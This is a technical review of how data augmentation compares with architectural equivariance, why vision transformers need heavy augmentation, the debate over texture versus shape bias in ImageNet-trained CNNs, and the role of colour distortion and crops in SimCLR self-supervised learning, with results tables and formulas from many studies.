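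Stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights within one training run, takes less computation. In 2026, Huang and colleagues analysed it for networks near the end of training on augmented data. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the averaging improves equivariance by more than its general effect on the loss would explain. They also observed the improvement on five image datasets, with networks including CNNs and vision transformers.

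### Equivariance at scale

If a network can learn a symmetry from augmented data, building that symmetry into the architecture might become unnecessary once data and computing power are plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using a problem with an exact symmetry. Their transformers received the shapes and positions of falling, colliding rigid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it.

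They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. For a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$, the lowest losses followed

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half as large throughout. According to the formulas, the ratio of the losses falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to show that the advantage shrinks.

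These runs had practically unlimited data. Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computation at $10^{18}$ operations and trained on fewer examples, repeating each one more often. The equivariant transformer's lead widened. Training the standard transformer on randomly transformed copies closed the gap when they repeated each example thousands of times. With one pass through the data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

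Counting arithmetic operations makes the equivariant design look more efficient than it is in practice. The design uses many small operations that run inefficiently on graphics processors, so an equivariant run could take ten times as long as a standard run with the same count. By the fitted formula, ten times the computation would reduce the standard transformer's loss by a factor of 1.85, which is nearly the equivariant design's whole advantage. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to narrow the difference in speed. They also note that they studied only one task, with budgets about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of 2024.

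A 2025 study of forces between atoms, described earlier, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. But AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, relies less on built-in symmetry than its predecessor. The earlier system had equivariance to rotations and shifts built into the component that places atoms in space. AlphaFold 3 replaced that component with a network that works directly on atom coordinates and learns from randomly rotated and shifted copies. The new system was more accurate on many tasks, but its developers changed much else at the same time, so the improvement does not show what effect removing equivariance had.

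### Molecules and test-time averaging

A cleaner comparison changes only how the network handles rotation. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, give each atom its own coordinate axes, which turn with the molecule. An ordinary network then processes the atom's surroundings in those coordinates, so its results don't depend on how the molecule is turned. Using one random set of axes for the whole molecule instead amounts to data augmentation, with the architecture and settings unchanged.

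They trained both versions on different amounts of data to predict a molecule's dipole moment and one of its energy levels. The equivariant network's error fell faster as the amount of data grew, but with little data the augmented network sometimes had the lower error. This contradicts the common expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce. Random transformations may have provided a benefit besides invariance, as with flips in the exchange-rate study.

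In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) trained a three-dimensional CNN to remove noise from pictures of molecules. When trained with random rotations, it learned to treat rotated molecules consistently even from 1% of the data, about 11,000 molecules. But its internal representations of the same molecule still differed between orientations, so the network seems to have learned to handle each orientation separately, which may require more weights.

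Their results for generating new molecules are harder to interpret. The CNN produced stable molecules 72% of the time and the equivariant network 41%, but only 57% of the CNN's molecules were unique, compared with 95% of the equivariant network's. The CNN had 111 million weights and the equivariant network 0.5 million, because training a larger equivariant network took too long. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how slowly equivariant networks train than of how equivariance affects the quality of the molecules.

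The outcome can also depend on how each network makes predictions after training. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared networks that classified points in a plane, where the two classes alternate like petals with up to 12-fold rotational symmetry. The equivariant network averaged its outputs over all rotations of a point. At 12-fold symmetry, it needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy, while an unconstrained network needed 6,400. A network that averaged over rotations only during training failed to reach 80% at any symmetry of threefold or higher. When it also averaged at test time, it matched the equivariant network exactly.

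With test-time averaging, the two networks perform the same computation, so the exact match was inevitable, as Adly acknowledges. The failure without averaging does not show that ordinary augmentation would fail, because Adly's training loss used the average output over all copies, which can be right when single outputs are wrong. For example, outputs of 3 and −1 average to 1, which has the correct sign even though the network misclassifies the second copy. Ordinary augmentation would penalise the −1 directly. The experiment does show that a fair comparison must allow both networks the same computation at test time.

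Adly also built in a false symmetry by averaging over the wrong angles. This did clearly worse than the correct symmetry and probably worse than no symmetry.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The conflict comes partly from how often training repeats its examples. In the experiments with rigid objects, augmentation matched the equivariant transformer after thousands of passes through the data but gave no benefit in a single pass. Large models often train for only a few passes, so augmentation has little opportunity to make up for structure the architecture lacks.

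The kind of output matters too. A classifier only has to give the same answer for every rotation of its input, whereas a predicted force or object outline has to turn with the input. Nowara and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found no advantage for equivariant CNNs in image classification. Both they and Huang and colleagues cite 2022 experiments on images projected onto a sphere, in which large networks trained on augmented data matched equivariant ones at classification but not at outlining objects.

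However, equivariant layers often need specialised operations that slow them down, so an ordinary network can be larger or train for more steps in the same time. The slowdown varies between designs, and the molecular network with local axes ran four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used equivariant network. Finally, rotational symmetry is exact for the laws of physics but only approximate for photographs. Many of the changes that photographs undergo, such as cropping and different lighting, have no equivariant layer that could replace augmentation.

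### Vision transformers and their need for data

The Vision Transformer (ViT) assumes less about images than a CNN does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), where they trained it on three image datasets of very different sizes and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The base network has 86 million weights and the large one has 307 million.

| Initial training set | Images | Base ViT | Large ViT |
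| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the large Vision Transformer (ViT) did worse than the small one, and both did worse than comparable CNNs. ViTs overtook the CNNs when trained on the largest dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

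A few months later, Touvron and colleagues at Facebook showed that much of this need for data depended on the training recipe. In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers* (2021), they trained DeiT, which has the same architecture as the base ViT, on ImageNet alone, using RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing and repeated copies of each image. It reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original recipe at the same resolution. At a lower resolution, they also measured the effect of changing one part of the recipe.

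| Recipe | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 81.8% |
| Without RandAugment | 79.6% |
| Without repeated copies | 76.5% |
| Without mixup and CutMix | 75.8% |
| With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW | 74.5% |

Steiner and colleagues measured the trade-off between data and augmentation more broadly in *How to Train Your ViT?* (2022). They trained ViTs of several sizes with many combinations of mixup, RandAugment, dropout and other regularisers. With a suitable combination and enough computation, networks trained on ImageNet-21k matched those trained on JFT-300M, which has about 20 times as many images.

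The benefit depended on how long training lasted. Almost any added augmentation or regularisation helped on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-21k almost all of it hurt in 30-pass runs, and it helped the larger networks only when training lasted 300 passes. Chou's 2026 experiments with crops showed the same pattern. Augmentation can therefore replace data, but the network needs more computation to benefit from it.

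### Fully connected networks

Bachmann and colleagues tested the extreme case, networks with no image-specific structure. They shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and augmented them with flips, crops and mixup. The table shows results for a network of six blocks, with a ResNet-18 for comparison.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, no augmentation, 100 passes | 58.1% | 8.7% |
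| Fully connected, augmentation, 5,000 passes | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Fully connected, first trained on ImageNet-21k without augmentation | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| Fully connected, first trained on ImageNet-21k with augmentation | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 93.2% | 69.7% |

The network performed better on CIFAR-10 when trained with augmentation on the dataset's own 50,000 pictures than when trained with 12 million additional photographs but no augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that augmentation provides useful invariances and not just a bigger dataset. The augmented run was also 50 times as long, although the network would probably have overfitted in a longer run without augmentation.

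The learned weights support their explanation. With augmentation, the network's first layer developed more localised features, each responding to a small region of the image, as a convolutional filter does by design. The network still had trouble finding objects away from the centre. Averaging the predictions of a 12-block version over 100 random crops raised its ImageNet accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%.

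As computation $C$ increased, the best number of examples grew like $C^{0.65}$ and the best number of weights like $C^{0.35}$, whereas language models do best when the two grow about equally. Brehmer and colleagues found a similar contrast. With ten times the computation, their standard transformer should process about five times as much data with twice as many weights, while for their equivariant transformer these factors are roughly reversed. In both studies, the network with less built-in structure benefited more from additional data, though Brehmer and colleagues also suggest other causes, such as differences in initialisation and width-to-depth ratio.

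### What the need for augmentation reveals

Augmentation may help a network by supplying an assumption that its architecture lacks. The results for fully connected networks fit this explanation, as do LeCun and colleagues' digit experiments of 1998. The evidence is less clear that augmentation teaches a ViT what convolution builds into a CNN, even if the ViT needs heavy augmentation to match the CNN.

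The augmentations that help most in the DeiT recipe have little to do with space. Removing mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, while removing RandAugment, which includes rotations, shears and shifts, lowered it by 2.2. Mixup requires no knowledge of images. Random crops and flips stayed in every run, so these results may understate the effect of spatial augmentation, but much of the benefit must come from general regularisation.

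Switching from AdamW to plain stochastic gradient descent had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy by 7.3 points with the same architecture and augmentation. Two other runs, one without random erasing and one without a regulariser that skips layers at random, failed to train properly. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the training settings needed retuning. Bachmann and colleagues found that fully connected networks generalised better with large batches, whereas researchers have struggled to keep CNNs accurate with them. An architecture trained with a recipe tuned for another can therefore seem to lack an assumption when it only needs different training.

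Model size is another confounding factor. In the exchange-rate study, wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from augmentation than narrower ones, although all had the same convolutional structure. CNNs also benefit from modern training recipes. In the test with moved objects, switching from the basic recipe to the heavier one raised the ResNet-50's score on ordinary photographs by 4.2 points and the ViT's by 5.2.

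Direct measurements of equivariance also weaken the inference. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) compares 410 image classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and networks based on fully connected layers. Blurring before subsampling, an architectural change meant to reduce sensitivity to shifts, lowered equivariance error less than a better training recipe or a larger model or dataset could. All the model types were less equivariant on new images than on training images, and the drop on unfamiliar images was about as large for CNNs as for ViTs. This agrees with the earlier finding that trained ResNets and ViTs have similar invariances.

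Bachmann and colleagues describe a more direct test from 2019, in which d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a CNN for a while, converted it to the equivalent fully connected network and continued training with every weight free to change. The network performed well if the convolutional phase had lasted long enough. A fully connected network can therefore represent a good solution and keep it during training, but it lacks a bias that leads it there from a random start.

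## Crops, colour changes and the preference for texture over shape

A CNN trained on ImageNet tends to classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people call it a cat. Many researchers took this as a basic difference between convolutional networks and human vision. Researchers later reversed the tendency in a standard CNN by changing only its augmentation. More recently, researchers have disputed what the original test measured.

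### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the test pictures with style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the texture of another. They combined photographs of objects with textures, both drawn from a set of 16 categories, to make pictures such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly before they were combined.

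Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

For the image of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The calculation excludes any other answer, such as "clock".

Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

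| Observer | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

One explanation is that ImageNet does not require a network to recognise whole shapes. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, classifies images using small patches, without using how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet class 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

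Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. BagNet's score fell to 10.0% on these pictures, while a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%. This ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict pictures. Repainting is augmentation based on the assumption that texture does not matter. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data, not from the design of the network.

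### Learning shape when the labels require it

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures whose shape and texture indicated different classes, using the shape as the correct label in some runs and the texture in others.

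Their clearest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. Both cues are letters, so neither is inherently harder to identify. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and time. A BagNet limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels learned the small letters better than the large ones, confirming that naming the large letter requires information from a wider area.

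Convolution therefore does not prevent a network from learning shape. But in each run only one of the two cues predicted the label, so the experiment does not show which cue CNNs rely on more when both predict it, as in ordinary photographs of cats.

### Why crops make outlines unreliable

The networks in the 2018 study had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and training on ImageNet usually includes random resized crops. Hermann and colleagues compared these with a fixed central crop.

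| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crop | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, central crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered the shape bias of all four networks and raised their accuracy. Hermann and colleagues' explanation is that objects in ImageNet are often large and central, so the visible part of the outline varies from crop to crop, while almost any part of a cat shows fur.

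Suppose a square object covers the central half of a square picture's area, and all crops are square. If each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the picture, only about 35% of crops contain the object's complete outline, but every crop contains some of its surface. Raising the minimum crop area to 64% increases the share with a complete outline to about 88%. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell as they increased the minimum area.

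Cutout, which hides a square of the picture, can also interrupt an outline. In networks trained on central crops without flips, it lowered shape bias from 25.2% to 20.3%. With random crops, it raised shape bias from 19.5% to 21.4%, perhaps because the crops had already made outlines unreliable.

Crops do not account for most of the texture bias, though. Without them, all four networks still classified by texture in more than 60% of the answers that matched either texture or shape.

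### Colour changes, blur and noise

Other augmentations make surface detail less reliable and leave the outline mostly intact. Colour distortion changes the colour of an animal's fur, and blur and noise obscure its fine pattern. Hermann and colleagues applied each of these to about half of the training pictures, together with random crops. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 25.2% with blur, 25.8% with colour distortion and 30.7% with noise. Rotating pictures by multiples of 90 degrees, which preserves both texture and outline, left shape bias almost unchanged at 19.4%.

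They then combined the methods in a ResNet-50. Each row of the table adds one change to all those above it. The middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict pictures that the network classified by shape and by texture.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random crops and flips | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
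| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| 270 passes through the data instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The largest single increase, 12.6 points, came from removing small crops. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, and most of the 5.5-point loss came with the last three changes. On a separate set of hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, so the network also improved on pictures with little texture.

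Small crops can raise ImageNet accuracy while reducing shape bias, because texture is a useful cue in ordinary photographs. They train a network to recognise objects from parts of their surface, which also helps it classify the test photographs. A developer who tunes augmentation for ImageNet accuracy alone can therefore increase texture bias unintentionally.

### How much of the bias belongs to the architecture

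Architecture has some effect on shape bias. With the same kind of random crops, AlexNet's shape bias was 17 percentage points higher than VGG-16's, a bigger difference than cropping made in any of the four networks. But architectures that seemed likely to favour shape did not do so consistently. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

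The same architecture can also have a very different shape bias in different software, so one score is weak evidence about an architecture. The AlexNet in the 2018 study had a shape bias of 42.9%, but Geirhos and colleagues later measured 25.3% for a PyTorch version trained with random crops.

Texture-biased networks also retain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of the last convolutional block in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Shape accuracy fell after the next step, which averages the responses over all positions. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture from the convolutional layers, but shape accuracy declined in the fully connected layers that follow.

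Hermann and colleagues attribute texture bias to training on ImageNet rather than to the inductive biases of CNNs, but their results support a slightly weaker conclusion. The architecture does not fix the bias, because the shape bias of one ResNet-50 design ranged from 19.5% to 62.2%. But an inductive bias determines which of the available cues a network learns to use, so data and architecture can both contribute. The experiments do show that the 22.1% shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 does not measure what convolution alone favours.

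### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network recognises either shape or texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

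This objection does not explain away Hermann and colleagues' results. Their full recipe halved the number of texture answers but also more than tripled that of shape answers. Similarly, switching a ResNet-50 from random to central crops raised shape answers from 11.7% to 16.3% of all pictures.

The cue-conflict pictures are a more serious problem. In one, there is so much elephant texture that the keyboard is hard to see. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and scored how well their answers agreed, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict pictures but only 0.29 for the textures.

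The measured preference for texture also depends on the list of permitted answers. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the correct shape in 4% of the pictures on average and the correct texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the same networks and pictures gave averages of 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Based on these averages, shape's share of the correct answers rose from 16% to 40%.

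Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate pictures for shape and texture, drawn from 20 categories. For each picture they find the position $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's ranking of all classes, then average over the $N$ pictures:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place and 1/100 in hundredth place. The researchers calculate this score separately for shape and texture, so an improvement in one cannot hide a decline in the other.

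The new measure changed several conclusions about ResNet-50. Texture accounted for 0.49 of the network's combined sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test, which used cue-conflict pictures. Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny disturbances designed to fool it, raised shape preference on the old test but had no significant effect on the new one. Storing the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits also raised their shape bias on the old test, but on the new test they got worse at both cues.

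The shape pictures come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture pictures from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. Because no picture puts shape and texture in conflict, the value of 0.49 does not show how often a ResNet-50 would choose shape if they did conflict. A different choice of categories could also change the value.

### Removing one cue at a time

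In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues had earlier raised other objections to the 2018 pictures. The texture often covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the shape. It can also carry colours and fragments of outlines. People may have leaned towards shape because they answered by clicking on icons that were simple shapes.

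Their alternative removes part of the information from ordinary photographs and measures the share of accuracy that remains:

- **Texture.** A filter smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges.
- **Overall shape.** The program cuts the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 patches and shuffles them.
- **Local shape.** The program does the same with a grid of 6 by 6 patches, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
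- **Colour.** The program converts the picture to grey.

Twenty people took the test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy relative to the original photographs.

| Observer | Without texture | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Without colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
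| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| ViT | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT, trained with images and text | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

A network that used only texture should have stayed accurate when the patches were shuffled, because each patch keeps its texture. But the basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy in the 6-by-6 test. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that the 2018 test made this look like a texture bias.

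The 80% and 28% figures are only partly comparable, because the two changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that their texture filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates false edges between patches. Removing the remaining texture might have reduced the network's accuracy much further.

Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids this problem. When texture was removed, the ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. So the network depends on texture more than people do, even if it also depends on local shape.

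The modern training recipe more than doubled the ResNet-50's score on pictures with broken local shape, without changing its architecture. Burgert and colleagues think stronger augmentation probably contributed, along with other regularisation and longer training. They also caution that some augmentations resemble the test, since Cutout, like shuffling, disrupts an object's outline. Architecture or capacity may still matter, since EfficientNet scored low.

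They also trained ResNet-50 networks with the same crops and flips on different kinds of image. Satellite and aerial classifiers depended more on texture than classifiers of everyday photographs did, and medical classifiers depended more on colour. This is further evidence that the cues a CNN uses depend on what separates the classes in its training data.

### Two objects from the same patches

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested more directly whether models use the overall arrangement of an image. They used an image generator to make 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a model cannot tell the pictures apart by the textures and small details within the patches.

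A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine animal categories, random guessing gets 1 in 81 pairs right, or 1.2%. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7% on the 72 pairs. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so details where neighbouring patches meet are not enough to solve the task.

Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raised the shape bias of CNNs considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The 2018 remedy may therefore have taught networks to ignore texture without teaching them much about how the parts of an object fit together. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict pictures raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did, which supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to textured backgrounds.

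Training also made a large difference among vision transformers. A ViT trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while a ViT of the same size class trained to match images with text scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two points. The two models differed in both training task and amount of training data, so the comparison does not show which caused the gap.

### Starting with blurred, pale images

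Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs whose sharpness, contrast and colour improve in the same order. The strength of each change depends on the stage of training, whereas ordinary augmentation draws it at random.

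The program assigns each pass through the data an age of $t$ months, from birth to 25 years, and makes three changes to every picture:

1. It blurs the picture, using less blur as the age increases.
2. It splits the picture into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold $T_t$.
3. It mixes the picture with a grey copy, using less grey as the age increases.

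The threshold in the second step is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture. $C_t$ is human sensitivity to contrast at that age, scaled from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $C_t = 0$, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the program deletes nothing.

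Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A schedule that advanced four months per pass gave a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. Advancing two months per pass raised the shape bias to 0.83, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with ordinary training. Advancing one month per pass gave a shape bias of 0.90. The four-month schedule avoided the loss of accuracy that accompanied a high shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, although the datasets and training recipes differ.

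They also tested the three changes separately, using the schedule of two months per pass.

| What improves during training | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast had by far the largest effect, although earlier studies had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that strong broad patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak patterns mostly carry texture. Deleting weak patterns therefore removes texture more selectively than blur does. Each row comes from a single trained network, so small differences between rows mean little.

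In another run, the researchers kept the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but shuffled their order. After the stage corresponding to about 20 months of age, the natural order produced a markedly higher shape bias than the shuffled one. Shuffling, which is closer to ordinary augmentation, is therefore less effective at producing a shape bias. The network trained in the natural order developed its bias early and kept it as the pictures became sharp and colourful.

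The gains extended to a test without cue-conflict pictures. Lu and colleagues showed networks scenes whose layout forms a hidden shape, such as a panda or a teapot. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the slowest schedule identified the shape in 36.2% of scenes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs. Like the anagram results, this shows that a high shape bias does not guarantee that a network can recognise overall shape.

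Lu and colleagues trained all of these networks, including the ordinary one, without very small crops, because they expected such crops to make shape harder to learn. The ordinary network still scored only 0.34, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that larger crops alone leave most of the texture bias in place.

### What remains of the original claim

When texture and shape conflict, CNNs trained on ImageNet with basic recipes choose texture far more often than people do, so the 2018 observation holds in a limited form. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds this pattern in standard networks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The size of the gap between networks and people is uncertain because textured backgrounds, unclear pictures and the list of permitted answers affect the score.

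Reliance on local detail, including texture and small pieces of outline, fits all of these results better than reliance on texture alone. The shuffled photographs show that a basic ResNet-50 also depends on intact local shapes, and the anagrams show that it makes little use of how parts are arranged.

Not all CNNs prefer texture to shape. Depending on how they were trained, ResNet-50 networks had shape biases from about 20% to 90%. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that recent studies increasingly find shape-based processing in newer vision models. Newer models still have trouble when shape is the only cue. *BareBones* (2026) removed all colour and texture from pictures, and the performance of 26 vision-language models collapsed. Such pictures are unlike most training images, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop.

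The evidence that augmentation affects the preference for texture over shape is stronger for changes of appearance than for crops. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks and found that augmentations that distort texture increased the preference for shape on both the old and the new test. Their baseline already used random crops, so they did not measure the effect of the crops. The most direct evidence on crops is still Hermann and colleagues' comparison of random and central crops, which relies on the disputed cue-conflict pictures. Testing the same pairs of networks on visual anagrams would show whether small crops also weaken the recognition of overall shape.

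## Augmentation in learning without labels

Much of self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled images, uses augmentation in place of labels. The program makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to give them similar embeddings. This teaches the network to ignore whatever differs between the copies, so the choice of alterations matters even more than it does when labels also guide training. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) points out that this choice relies on prior knowledge about the type of input.

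### SimCLR step by step

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which trains on batches of $N$ photographs as follows:

1. Make two copies of each photograph. Each copy gets its own random resized crop, possible flip, colour distortion and possible blur. The colour distortion includes a one-in-five chance of conversion to grey.
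2. Pass all $2N$ copies through a ResNet, which gives an embedding $h$ for each.
3. Pass each embedding through a small extra network, the projection head, which gives a shorter list of numbers $z$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every two of these lists.
5. For each copy, compute a loss that is small if its partner is more similar to it than the other copies in the batch are.
6. Update the weights. After training, discard the projection head and keep the embedding $h$.

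For copy $i$ with partner $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter. This is the usual classification loss for the question "which of these copies comes from the same photograph?"

For example, a batch of one cat photograph and one dog photograph gives four copies. With $\tau = 0.5$, a cat copy that has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each dog copy has a loss of 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.10. A network that gave every image the same output would therefore have the higher loss, even though its outputs for partners would be identical.

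Researchers measure what the network has learned by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its embeddings. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.3% for one trained with labels and the same augmentations. A ResNet-50 four times as wide reached 76.5% with SimCLR.

### Why crops need colour distortion

Chen and colleagues tested transformations including cropping, Cutout, rotation, blur and colour distortion, both separately and in pairs. Because ImageNet photographs differ in size, they first cropped and resized every image, then applied the transformations to only one of its two copies. Transforming only one copy lowered accuracy overall but let them study the other transformations without additional cropping.

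With any single transformation, the network could match the copies almost perfectly but did not produce good embeddings. Combining two transformations made the matching harder and the embeddings much better. The best pair was cropping and colour distortion.

Chen and colleagues explain that crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. Two crops of a cat on a green sofa may both be mostly green, so a network can match them without recognising the cat or the sofa. They showed that a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each intensity, is enough to tell photographs apart. Distorting the colours of each copy separately makes this shortcut unreliable.

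They then varied the strength of the colour distortion, training for about 100 passes.

| Colour distortion | ImageNet accuracy, SimCLR | ImageNet accuracy, training with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-eighth strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Half strength | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Full strength, with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment instead | 61.1% | 77.1% |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR but slightly harmed training with labels. AutoAugment, which uses labelled data to find its policy, worked best for training with labels but worse than simple colour distortion for training without them. An augmentation can therefore help self-supervised learning by removing an easy way to match copies of an image, even if it does not help training with labels.

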